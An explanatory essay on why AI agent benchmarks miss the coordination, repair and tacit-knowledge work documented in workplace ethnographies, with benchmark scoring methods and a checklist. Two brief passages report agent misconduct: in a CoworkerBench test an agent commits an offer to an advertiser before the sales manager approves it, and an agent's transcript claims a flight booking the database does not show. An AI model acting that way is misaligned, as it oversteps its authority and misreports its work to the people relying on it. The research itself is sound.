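# What agent benchmarks miss about the invisible coordination work in real jobs

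## Coordination work and how AI agents are tested

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, over many steps to complete a task. Researchers compare agents on agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an environment to work in and a grader that scores the result. People often use these scores to judge which jobs AI could take over. But jobs also involve much work that is on nobody's task list, such as finding out who knows what, getting approval, waiting for colleagues and sorting out misunderstandings. Sociologists have studied this coordination work since the 1980s, but few agent benchmarks include it.

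*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human resources. After two firms merge, someone must determine the service dates of a group of employees, the dates from which the employer counts their time at the firm. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts it requires are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the person doing the work contacts first.

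### The work around the task

Most of what this employee does is *articulation work*, the work of fitting tasks and people together. The sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea with a team that studied medical work. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) applies the term to joining up tasks, sequences of tasks and whole lines of work so that the work keeps flowing. Two years earlier, Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star had listed its components as assembling, scheduling, monitoring and coordinating the steps that a production task needs. The human resources employee does all of these by collecting the documents, booking the consultant before the deadline, checking whether the benefits administrator has replied, and holding back the calculation until the pieces agree. Articulation work also includes handing work over and recovering from errors.

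Strauss noticed that people do coordination work even when it isn't their official assignment. His example is secretaries on research projects, whose colleagues value them highly but seldom credit them. This is one way work becomes *invisible work*, which a result depends on but which job descriptions, records and measures of output leave out. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) argue that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as a finished artifact or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators change with the setting. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organization research, summarizes the article's cases as ones where others see the product but not the worker, the worker but not the product, or neither.

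In the merger example, the indicator is probably a column of dates in a personnel system. A manager who looks at it sees the dates but learns nothing about the phone calls. A benchmark's graders are also indicators, so a 1999 argument about software for cooperative work is relevant to AI evaluation.

Coordination is even harder to see when work runs smoothly. Strauss observed that when a routine operation goes to plan, neither staff nor patient complains about a lack of coordination, and it becomes visible only when something disrupts it. People then have to carry out *repair*, which means restoring a machine, a procedure or a shared understanding after it breaks down so that work can go on. *The organization is a repair shop*, a study of a German metalworking firm, uses the word for what people do to cope when things go wrong. Suppose the employee has finished half the dates when the consultant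 mentions that the handbook in the shared folder is an old edition. Repair here includes finding out which dates are wrong and who has already received them.

*Tacit knowledge*, a concept from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people cannot readily put into words and that others learn through practice. The benefits administrator may reliably sense which of the acquired firm's records to distrust but be unable to state a rule. Knowledge that is merely unwritten is easier to get, because the employee can ask for it.

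Barres, Barton and their colleagues add a pair of terms that describe the task, where Strauss's describe what people do about it. *Technical difficulty* is how hard a task is once the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are given. *Organizational difficulty* comes from the task's dependence on other people's knowledge, decisions, interests and timing. The two can vary independently, and the paper has an example for each combination:

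| | Low technical difficulty | High technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low organizational difficulty** | Calculating current inventory from the firm's own records system | Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification |
| **High organizational difficulty** | Determining service dates after a merger | Designing a clinical trial protocol for a new drug |

The number of people involved in a job does not measure how difficult it is to organize. Ten people with separate pieces of work may hardly need to coordinate, whereas a nurse giving one routine dose of medicine has to wait for a physician to order it and a pharmacist to check it.

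Organizational difficulty and articulation work only partly overlap. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues largely assume that labour has already been divided, so the difficulty lies in navigating among people's existing posts. They also treat tools, equipment and money as part of the technical side. Strauss counts both dividing labour and securing resources among the processes that hold a project together. A benchmark could therefore cover organizational difficulty completely and still leave out much of the work of settling who does what, and with what resources.

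### How a benchmark tests an agent

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the parts of a test. A task has defined inputs and success criteria. The agent receives a written description of the task and a set of tools, and works in an environment such as a copy of a code repository or a mock airline booking system. Software called the agent harness carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness. A few environments also include a *simulated colleague*, a coworker played by a language model or a script.

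When the agent stops, a grader examines the transcript of the run, the state in which the agent left the environment, or both. The transcript may not match the final state. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the grader finds no reservation in the database. Some graders are code, which is fast and repeatable but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Others are language models that apply a written rubric, which can handle more open-ended work but are less consistent. Evaluators calibrate these models against the judgments of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

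Graders often inspect an end state. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the bug-fixing test SWE-bench inspects a code patch and its repository, while Terminal-Bench 2.0 inspects the final state of a sealed-off virtual computer. WorkBench checks a mock office database, including for unwanted side effects. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, also gives credit for intermediate objectives.

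Suppose a benchmark builder wants to turn the service dates into a task. The obvious way is to put the handbook, the merger agreement and a table of hiring dates into a folder, then instruct the agent to compute each employee's service date, follow the merger agreement wherever the documents disagree, and save the result under a given file name. A script compares the file with the right answers. This is a good test item, but it leaves out nearly everything that made the job hard. The agent doesn't have to get information from the consultant, the administrator or the former employees, because what it needs is already in the folder. The instructions also settle which source prevails, a decision that might have needed somebody's signature in the firm.

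Benchmark builders have good reason to spell out what a task requires. Anthropic's guide advises that two experts should be able to independently reach the same verdict on a run, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, because ambiguous tasks make scores noisy. The guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, which showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own.

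Still, a fair test doesn't have to tell the agent everything. It may be enough that the agent could have found out. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which places an agent in a simulated organization, records for every check where in that simulation the agent could have learned what it had to do. A benchmark builder who does this can leave a rule out of the instructions and still defend the grade. Building such a test takes much more work than setting up a folder and a script.

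Agents also vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. One *CoworkerBench* task makes the agent a television programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. The researchers ran it three times with Astra 6.2, an OpenAI model. In one run the agent passed every check. In the other two it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it. Three measures treat this record differently:

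- **pass@1** is the success rate on a single run, averaged over tasks. This task contributes one third.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs. Under pass@3 this task counts as solved.
- **pass^k** is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all k runs. Under pass^3 this task counts as failed.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Anthropic's example uses a 75% success rate and three runs, which gives the agent about a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%.

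These formulas apply to individual tasks, and using them on a benchmark's average can mislead. An agent that always solves three tasks out of four and never solves the fourth scores 75% on pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. An agent with a 75% chance of solving each task has the same expected pass@1, but its expected pass@3 is 98% and its expected pass^3 is 42%. An employer could work around the first agent's failures by not giving it the fourth task, but couldn't predict when the second agent would fail.

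pass@k suits a tool that proposes several solutions when only one needs to work. The case for pass^k is much stronger for an agent that works among coworkers, because its emails take effect as soon as it sends them. In one of the two failed runs, the television agent tried to withdraw its offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

### Two lines of research

Research on articulation work developed separately from benchmarking. The idea, as *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarizes it, is that the parts of collaborative work do not line up by themselves. Strauss, Gerson and Star wrote about it in the 1980s, when ethnographers were observing coordination in hospitals, offices and control rooms. Computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people work together through computers, formed in the same decade and took up the idea, notably in a 1992 paper by Kjeld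 Schmidt and Liam Bannon.

Strauss was already drawing on Star's study of an AI research programme, whose members would separate out a problem, work on it alone for a while and then have to fit it back into the common project. Star's 1989 chapter *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions* (reprinted 2015) has a section titled "From the Turing Test to the Durkheim Test". Alan Turing's test puts one machine into a conversation, whereas the sociologist Émile Durkheim studied groups.

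Early benchmarks posed a single narrow task, such as classifying images. As models mastered these, builders moved on to harder tests of knowledge and reasoning, then to tests of agents working in code repositories and on websites, and by 2025 to tasks from professional work. *Harder Than the Task* recounts that builders raised the difficulty throughout by changing the task itself, so that it required more knowledge, more steps or a longer text to read.

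Researchers applied the older idea to people who use AI before they applied it to tests of AI. In 2024 Boulus-Rødje and colleagues, cited in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, found academics doing articulation work around generative AI by breaking up tasks for it, monitoring its output and adjusting to its limits. Evaluators seem to have followed in 2026. In May *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, by Hua, Na and colleagues, derived a reporting form for benchmarks partly from Lucy Suchman's research on how people use plans and partly from Star's work with James Griesemer on objects that different groups share. Its authors knew of no earlier benchmark design derived from that body of research. In November the *CoworkerBench* paper cited Suchman on the design of its environment. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of human-agent collaboration in science, made articulation work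 one of three dimensions for describing how much coordination a system must support.

*Harder Than the Task* reaches a similar conclusion from organization theory, drawing on James Thompson's work on interdependent tasks and Friedrich Hayek's on dispersed knowledge. It cites none of Strauss, Star or Suchman. Two traditions with different starting points therefore identify much the same gap, which is some evidence that the gap is real. The *CoworkerBench* paper should not count as additional independent evidence, because it shares a first author and a company, Mercor, with *Harder Than the Task*.

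*Harder Than the Task* describes the usual benchmark as holding the organizational setting at a "null value". The prompt states the goal, the information is provided or within reach, the agent has the authority to act, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Barres and colleagues do not regard this as an error, because holding everything else constant helps to measure technical skill, and including other people, real or simulated, makes a test harder to run reliably and fairly. But fewer than a quarter of the 522 prominent benchmarks they examined are described as including any organizational condition, so most of the scores in circulation come from tests of this kind. Hua and colleagues point out that writing a grant review from a dossier somebody else has selected is different work from searching the whole archive first, even though both end in a review. It is therefore unclear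 how much anyone can infer about a job from a score when the test supplied the goal, the information and the authority in advance.

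## Field studies of coordination in hospitals, offices, control rooms and software teams

Most of the classic studies of coordination work date from the 1980s and 1990s. They are ethnographies, for which researchers spent days or months in workplaces, watching people, taking notes or making recordings, and asking about what happened. Lucy Suchman's work on people using a photocopier and Julian Orr's on photocopier technicians come from the same tradition. Other studies looked at how people who depend on each other get through an ordinary working day.

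### Why plans need constant adjustment

Strauss called the whole course of tasks in a project its *arc of work*. In a 1985 article quoted by Allen and May (2017) in *Organizing Practice and Practising Organization*, he argued that people can plan part of the arc, but that unexpected events almost always change the tasks and how they fit together. Except in very standard projects, nobody knows the full arc until they look back on it. People who write benchmark tasks, by contrast, have usually worked out the arc beforehand.

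Strauss illustrates this with one of the least technical jobs on a hospital ward. After some routine operations, patients have to breathe deeply and cough up phlegm at regular intervals to prevent a chest infection. They can do much of this themselves, but it hurts, so nurses have to schedule it around the pain medication a physician prescribed, for times when the pain is not at its worst. The patient also has to cooperate, so a nurse has to explain the exercises, preferably before the operation, because afterwards many patients are too heavily medicated to take it in.

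Any of these links can fail. A busy nurse forgets the explanation, or an emergency operation leaves no time for it, and afterwards the patient refuses to cough. The staff may then bring in a respiratory therapist with a machine. The therapist's visits have to be timed to the nurse's pain relief, which may run late because the nurse was with another patient. If an infection develops anyway, the physician changes the treatment, everybody else has to adjust, and someone may have to win back the patient's trust. The original mistake causes trouble later in somebody else's work, so a test of a single task would be unlikely to catch it.

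Strauss lists negotiating, persuading, teaching, manipulating and coercing as ways people get others to do their part, and thinks work would soon stop without them.

Strauss places projects on two scales, from routine to nonroutine and from simple to complex. A hip replacement is complex because it involves many specialists, but routine because surgeons have done thousands. A task's difficulty can change while people are working on it, though. The hip replacement can stop being routine if complications set in and staff try one drug after another, treat the side effects, call in more specialists and lose patience with each other. Strauss and his colleagues called the result a "cumulative mess".

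Strauss contrasts hospital care with industrial production, which he describes using five conditions from Gerson: uniform products, clear goals, predictable tasks, few decisions and unambiguous evaluation. Patient care is more like the work of a car repair shop, except that patients take part in their own treatment and can disrupt it. Someone writing a benchmark task could reasonably aim for Gerson's five conditions, which suggests that benchmarks represent some kinds of work much better than others.

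Strauss's article is theoretical. It doesn't report the number of wards, patients or hours of observation, and two of its cases come from popular histories of the Second World War. It explains how coordination can fail on a ward but doesn't show how often this happens.

In later ethnographic research on hospital nurses, Davina Allen concluded that they act as "obligatory passage points", who channel and reshape the activities and materials that make up a patient's path through the hospital. Allen and May describe nurses monitoring how care is progressing, making sense of it and fitting its parts together, which requires knowing the organization as well as the medicine. If Allen is right, a test of only the physician's part of the job starts from a case that a nurse has already put in order.

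### Conflicting sources and absent colleagues

Gerson and Star's 1986 article, *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace*, is about office work in which people's information and procedures conflict. Gkeredakis, in *An 'Articulation' Perspective on Coordination of Project Work*, summarizes its finding that people who develop representations for information systems need a range of strategies to reconcile different viewpoints and incompatible assumptions. They often settle on a workaround, a local, temporary compromise that lets work continue.

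In the merger example, the employee might enter the dates from the merger agreement, mark the disputed ones and let the benefits administrator go ahead with the rest. That may be what the firm needs, but it would be hard to give credit for it using a script that compares the file to an answer key.

Software developers have a related problem whenever they assemble a program from parts that different people wrote. In *Recomposition*, Grinter (1998) studied this at three companies through observation and interviews, and took part in the work at two of them. Grinter spent three months at a toolmaker with fewer than 20 developers and did over 100 interviews there. The other two companies were much larger. Grinter did 14 interviews at one during a three-day visit and six at the other.

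A tool can usually combine two developers' versions of a module if they changed unrelated parts. If they changed the same lines for different reasons, they have to find each other and explain what they were trying to do. They often sit at one terminal and choose which lines to keep.

Developers also depended on people who were no longer there. They looked through old versions of a module to learn what problem its previous owner had been solving. If that person had left the company, the developers had only the code, any records and other people's memories. One developer admitted that when this took too many steps, the alternative was to "just kind of blast ahead and cross my fingers".

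Developers who adapted a product to a new type of computer also had to decide when to add their code to the main version. If they added it too early, poorly tested code could break the build, the assembled version that colleagues test their own changes against. If they waited too long, the main version would have changed so much that their code no longer fitted. The right moment depended on what everyone else was doing, so they asked whoever seemed to know, sometimes the person responsible for integration and sometimes a manager.

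Some developers also depended on other companies' software, and had to rework their own code whenever the supplier changed its product.

Grinter concludes that dependencies between pieces of code create dependencies between the people who own them. A bug-fixing test that gives an agent a repository nobody else is changing includes the dependencies in the code but not the ones between people.

### Working within earshot

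Unlike Grinter's developers, who knew they had to ask somebody something, staff in the London Underground's control rooms coordinate largely without asking. Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, describe the tacit practices by which staff pass information to each other while doing separate tasks. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of the paper they published a year earlier, gives details from the Bakerloo line, where they observed and interviewed control room staff and made audio and video recordings.

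Controllers there manage the gaps between trains, and a divisional information assistant works alongside them. When something goes wrong, they have to quickly call drivers and station managers and make announcements. Each listens to the other's calls, works out what has happened and makes the next call without waiting for instructions.

People also make it easy for others to overhear them. Controllers mutter the numbers to themselves while they are rewriting the timetable, which alerts colleagues that a change is coming. Once, a controller was on the phone and didn't notice a crisis on the line. The assistant tried to draw the controller's attention by glancing quickly back and forth between the line display and a monitor, without openly correcting someone in a different role.

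To interpret a colleague's glance or muttered number, people need to see the same screens and know what has already gone wrong that day and how the timetable has changed since. Heath and Luff expected that giving each person a separate display would harm coordination, because colleagues could no longer see what the others were looking at.

Heath and Luff (2000), in *Team work*, describe railway control rooms as having a clear allocation of tasks and detailed formal procedures. Staff there still depend on overhearing each other, so clearer procedures are unlikely to remove the need for informal coordination in an ordinary office.

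An agent normally works with what someone sends it and what it decides to look up. To test for anything like the coordination in a control room, a benchmark would have to include messages between other people, including at least one that matters to the agent's task.

### Workflow software in a print shop

Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), in *Workflow From Within and Without*, studied three sites where a British printing company did a government department's printing. Jobs arrived with little notice and very different deadlines, and the staff had informal ways to keep them moving. They listened for changes in the machines' pitch, which can mean that a paper tray is nearly empty, and refilled trays for colleagues who had stepped away. One site had a window between the shopfloor and the service counter, where Mary worked. Raised eyes and a nod through the window could be enough to pass her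 a job. She could take it because the office gave counter staff work that was easy to interrupt.

The print operators seldom took jobs in strict date order. An operator would search the in-tray for a long, routine job, set it running, and scan the next few jobs while it ran or leave a colleague to watch the machine over lunch. If a customer phoned in a regular order, staff might start printing before anyone had filled in the order form.

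The department's contract required the company to record this work in a computer system, which the researchers call PRINTFLOW PF2. Office staff registered each job, and printers used keypads on the shopfloor to enter who had started or finished a step and what materials they had used. PF2 treated a job as a series of steps with one operator each, and an operator could do only one step at a time. The work often didn't fit:

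| What the printers did | What PF2 required | What happened to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Started a job before the order arrived | A job number before any entry | The early work did not exist in the system |
| Scanned new jobs while a long one was printing | One step at a time for each operator | The scanning, which took the most labour, went unrecorded |
| Shared a large job among three people | One operator for each step | Two of the three could appear idle |
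| Took over a colleague's machine at lunchtime | The same operator from start to finish | The second operator had to pose as the first, whose lunch break disappeared |

Record-keeping also took time. A job with unusual materials could take several minutes to enter, and an operator might do tens of jobs in a day. At three minutes each, entering twenty such jobs would take an hour.

The London site kept using the keypads, along with the system's own shortcuts. One shortcut averaged the materials over a batch of jobs, so a job printed only on white paper could appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. Staff there worked overtime every week. In about six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days.

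The two northern sites stopped using the keypads. Printers wrote notes on the paperwork that travelled with each job, and one office worker typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the next morning.

The northern records would have satisfied the department, but they were reconstructions in PF2's categories. A benchmark designed from them would contain a neat series of one-person steps and none of the juggling. Other workflow records probably carry a similar risk. *'Colour, it's just a constant problem'*, a later paper on colour printing, describes a general pattern in which people translate their work to fit such systems, work around them or ignore them. But its print-industry examples come from the same study, so it adds little independent evidence.

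Bowers and colleagues allow that a system like PF2 can be reasonable if the company expects the extra work and includes the cost in its bid. They don't conclude that the department was wrong to want records.

### Why coordination stays invisible, and the risks of recording it

PF2 made some of the printers' work visible and hid the rest. According to *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, what counts as visible is open to negotiation, but the printers had little say because the contract had already settled it. Star and Strauss also discuss domestic workers whom others treat as "non-persons", and work that has become part of the background. In such cases someone could watch the work without counting it as work.

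Suchman's 1995 article *Making Work Visible* adds that the further people are from a job, the simpler it tends to look to them. This applies to managers who read reports, and presumably to benchmark builders who have never done the job.

Some coordination probably works better when nobody records it. The assistant's glance gives the controller a chance to fix a mistake without anyone having to mention it. Starting a print job before the order form arrives helps the customer, but an auditor might object. If people had to log such things, they might stop doing them.

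Records can also harm the people they describe. Suchman used the term "technologies of accountability" for systems that document actions people must answer for, and Bowers and colleagues apply it to PF2. The department inspected the system's reports every month, so a printer who left their machine to help with a colleague's job risked looking idle to the customer. A firm that wanted to teach agents how its staff coordinate would have to record far more than PF2 did, and the staff would have good reason to ask who else would see the records.

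### How much time coordination takes

None of these studies measures what share of a working day goes to coordination. The closest figure, which Grinter cites, is that software developers spend over half their time communicating with others, even though companies divide programs into modules partly so that developers need to talk less. The figure comes from a 1994 article by Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, who had developers keep time diaries and checked the diaries by direct observation.

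Time spent communicating does not reliably measure how much of the job a coding benchmark without colleagues misses. It includes some technical work, such as two developers discussing an algorithm, and leaves out some coordination, such as a print-shop worker reordering an in-tray without speaking to anyone. It is hard to tell which error is larger. The figure of one half is also more than thirty years old and covers one occupation.

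What counts as coordination depends on whose job it is, so better measurement would not fully solve this problem. Gkeredakis quotes an example from Fujimura, who studied cancer research. Making sure a centrifuge is available for an experiment is articulation work for a laboratory technician, but buying it is a task in its own right for the director who orders it and negotiates with the manufacturer. Researchers have to choose a point of view before they can count anything, and two careful studies of the same laboratory could report quite different shares of coordination work.

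### What a few sites can establish

A single well-observed case can show that a practice exists and how it works. For example, a study of one control room can show that staff do things to keep trains running that formal procedures don't cover. Such findings help in judging benchmarks. If every message in a test is addressed to the agent, the test can't measure whether the agent would act on something it overheard.

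Case studies are much weaker evidence of how common a practice is, what it costs or whether it occurs elsewhere. Bowers and colleagues don't count how often printers started jobs early, or estimate what waiting would have cost them. Grinter picked companies that succeeded in selling working software and were willing to host a researcher, so the study cannot show whether unsuccessful companies coordinate less or just differently. Over 100 of the roughly 120 interviews took place at the smallest of the three companies. Grinter partly made up for this by repeating core questions at each company and asking some of the developers to comment on the results.

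Researchers who study coordination probably prefer workplaces with plenty of it to observe. If so, these studies overstate how much coordination an average job involves.

The studies agree quite closely, but they are not independent. Grinter uses Strauss's concept of articulation work and cites the print shop study. Gkeredakis also uses Strauss's concepts, though in a new setting. Gkeredakis spent eight months with the team planning a British construction project worth about £600 million, and the fieldwork included more than 20 meetings and hundreds of documents.

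Much of the coordination in that project was finding outside support, working out what the regulations required and keeping information consistent over time. Only one team member knew the organization's internal procedures, having spent 12 years in other posts there. The project is some evidence that the concepts apply beyond hospitals and software, and that coordination involves more than conversations between departments.

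Most of the fieldwork predates remote work and office chat. People who work from home can't hear a colleague's phone call or see where the colleague is looking. But chat leaves text that an agent can read, so some coordination may be more accessible to agents now than it would have been in 1992.

Other findings did not depend on people sharing a room. One company Grinter studied had 700 developers spread over several continents, and some of them already sent out electronic messages to find out who was using their code. They lost these contacts when the other person left or changed projects, which could happen just as easily today.

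Some employers still see value in a shared room. In *There are new roles and new surroundings for some of our colleagues*, an article in the rail staff magazine Exchange Extra, a control employee says that working in one room has cut out many phone calls and made it clear whom to ask. This is only weak evidence, because a staff magazine is unlikely to print complaints about a reorganization. Overall, people still seem to need most of what the field studies describe, such as knowing what others are doing and when to act, even where they now meet those needs in other ways.

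### A checklist for judging benchmarks

These observations suggest asking of any benchmark, for each kind of coordination, whether the agent has to do it or is given the result, and whether doing it badly lowers the score. The field studies give no basis for weighting the kinds of coordination, and few jobs will involve all of them, so the number a benchmark covers doesn't measure its realism.

| Kind of coordination | Where researchers saw it | Question to ask about a benchmark |
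|---|---|---|
| Finding out who knows | Developers tracing a module's earlier owners (Grinter) | Does the agent have to work out whom to ask? |
| Reconciling sources | Office work with incompatible assumptions and procedures (Gerson and Star) | Do sources conflict, with no instruction about which one prevails? |
| Winning cooperation | Nurses preparing patients for painful exercises (Strauss) | Can someone refuse, or agree only after a good explanation? |
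| Timing | Developers adding code to a shared version (Grinter) | Can the right action fail because it comes too early or too late? |
| Setting priorities | Printers reordering their in-trays (Bowers and colleagues) | Do several jobs compete for the same people or equipment? |
| Acting before formal approval | Printers starting before the order form arrived (Bowers and colleagues) | Does the agent have to judge when it may start and when it must wait? |
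| Noticing what others are doing | Underground staff overhearing calls (AcaWiki) | Does the agent need information that nobody addressed to it? |
| Keeping others informed | Controllers muttering timetable changes (AcaWiki) | Do colleagues make worse decisions if the agent tells them nothing? |
| Correcting a colleague | The assistant's glances at the line display (AcaWiki) | Can a colleague be wrong, and does it matter how the agent points it out? |
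| Handing over | Printers covering each other's machines at lunch (Bowers and colleagues) | Does someone have to continue from where the agent stopped? |
| Replanning | Ward staff responding to complications (Strauss) | Does anything important change after the agent has started? |
| Accounting for the work | Northern print sites reconstructing their day (Bowers and colleagues) | Does the agent have to leave a record that others rely on, and does anyone check it against what the agent did? |

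## Field studies of repair and tacit knowledge

Other field studies looked closely at repair and tacit knowledge. Two of them involved earlier kinds of AI: a rule-based adviser on a photocopier in the early 1980s, and a program that began predicting sepsis in a hospital in 2018. Neither system could read a company's messages or write to its staff, as current agents can, so these two studies are useful mainly for showing what people had to do around the systems.

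### Following a photocopier's instructions

Xerox built large photocopiers with many functions, but customers could use only three or four of them, which competitors' machines also had. More detailed instructions threatened to overwhelm people. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, repeats a story that someone proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead tried an "expert help system", a program that showed instructions on a screen and moved on as the user completed each step.

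For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis that became a book in 1987, Suchman videotaped first-time users of this system. Some worked in pairs, so they told each other what they thought was happening. Suchman divided each session into four columns: what users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could, what it showed them, and the designers' reason for showing it. The machine could detect very little of what users did. Its sensors registered a closed cover or a page in the feeder, but nothing that anyone said.

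The program prompted users to specify what they wanted to copy and selected a matching plan. It then treated anyone who set off the right sensors as following that plan. In one session, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. They put only the first page in the feeder, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. The sensors registered a document, so the machine made four copies of page one. One user asked aloud, "So it made four of the first?" The display showed a message that the copies were ready, which seemed to confirm this. She put in page two, and an instruction appeared to remove the original. She thought it meant the page she had already removed. Nothing happened, because the machine couldn't continue until she took page two out.

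Suchman uses the term "garden path" for an error that nobody notices at the time because its effect looks correct. Users also thought they had made mistakes when they hadn't. Two people who wanted five copies of a bound document found a single copy in the tray and decided that something had gone wrong, but the machine needed a loose master copy of every page before it could make the five.

Users also interpreted the machine's behaviour as they would a person's. They took a new instruction as a sign that the last step was right, and the lack of one as a sign that they hadn't finished. When they closed the whole attachment for bound documents instead of the small cover inside it, the machine reset and returned to an earlier instruction, which some users mistook for the next step. A human helper would probably have rephrased the instruction or pointed at the cover.

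Benchmark graders that check only an end state have the same weakness as the copier's sensors. An agent can misunderstand what somebody wanted and still pass if the misunderstanding doesn't affect the state the grader checks.

### The dispute over plans

Suchman blamed the system's troubles on its designers' theory of action, which assumed that a plan produces what people do. Suchman argued that plans are resources that people consult before and during their work and use afterwards to explain it. A plan has to be vague because the details depend on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Instructions are like a shopping list, which lists what should end up in the cart but not how to find it or which brand to choose. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman says that people make plans and refer to them, but must actively fit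 them to the circumstances.

If Suchman is right, a benchmark task based on a written procedure will miss some of the work, as would one based on the print shop's records.

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the view that intelligence, including everyday action, consists of processing symbols. They attacked an example from Suchman's book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids but effectively abandons the plan once in the water. They replied that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. Their more important objection was that most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information, rather than fixed sequences of actions, and that a good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off course.

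Vera and Simon seem right about plans, but the copier went wrong even though its program already had a strategy in their sense. The program started from the last step of the procedure, worked back to the first condition the user had not met, and showed the instruction for that. It failed because it had only a few sensor readings to go on. Vera and Simon themselves say that planning without feedback from the situation is ineffective.

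Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, and Clancey (1993), in another paper called *Situated Action*, replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. Clancey denied that what happens in the brain is similar in kind to the symbols people create and use. A later paper, *Situated cognition*, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important interpretation of those claims.

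When testing agents, how much of the situation an agent can observe matters more than the argument about symbols. Current agents already choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, much as Vera and Simon describe. A test that puts every relevant fact in one folder makes the situation easy to observe.

### Technicians who share stories

Julian Orr joined Xerox's research centre in 1979 to provide technical support, and by 1984 he was studying the technicians the company sent to repair its copiers, according to Works in Progress. The resulting book, *Talking About Machines*, came out in 1996.

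According to the summary on the website For Work / Against Work, technicians diagnosed a fault by putting together a coherent story about the machine. They solved the most baffling problems by talking them over, and they told each other "war stories" about how they had worked through earlier ones. A manual could not replace this talk, because technicians were still finding out how the machines behaved in use, and the stories were their main way of keeping up.

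Geiger (2008), in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, quotes Orr's view that copier technicians maintain a "triangular relationship" between themselves, their customers and the machines. A technician who fixes a fault but leaves the customer misusing the copier will presumably be called back soon.

Orr had worked as a technician, which must have helped him follow the technicians' talk. But his book deliberately takes their point of view, so it is better evidence of how they use stories than of how often the manual would have been enough.

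### A laser nobody could build from articles

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, known as the TEA laser, that ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. None of them had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built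 the laser.

Some of this was secrecy. Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

In other cases the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried this couldn't overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

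Collins admits that the case suits the argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the knowledge was built into visible equipment. But *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case, in which Western scientists repeated Russian measurements of a property of sapphire only in 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western scientists.

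### Repair in ordinary work, and the case of Sepsis Watch

One of the laser scientists said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. Such frequent failure fits the argument of Jackson's *Rethinking Repair* (2014). Jackson proposes "broken world thinking", which starts the study of technology from erosion, breakdown and decay rather than from novelty and progress. On this view, repair goes on all the time, mostly through what Jackson calls "subtle acts of care" (quoted in Near Future Laboratory's *Repair and “broken world thinking”*, 2015). The chapter is partly a moral argument and doesn't measure how much repair people do, but it suggests that a test shouldn't confine breakdowns to a special category of error-recovery tasks.

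A system can also need repair when its software is working as intended. Sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, is treatable but often hard to diagnose early. In November 2018, Duke University's health system introduced Sepsis Watch, which used deep learning to estimate emergency patients' risk of sepsis. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied what happened when the hospital began using the tool.

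Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team relayed the program's warnings to the doctors. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious and asked why the program had picked out a particular patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in the *WIRED* article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". The arrangement also upset the hierarchy between doctors and nurses (PS News, 2023). So the nurses worked out new ways to pass on the warnings, using, among other things, their knowledge of the team's schedules.

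Elish and Watkins call this repair. The usual flow of information and authority had broken, and the nurses did not simply restore it. *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (McNealy, 2020), a mailing list post, shares an essay on the project which says that repair "is not about recovering a status quo". Repair in this sense includes settling on a new way of working.

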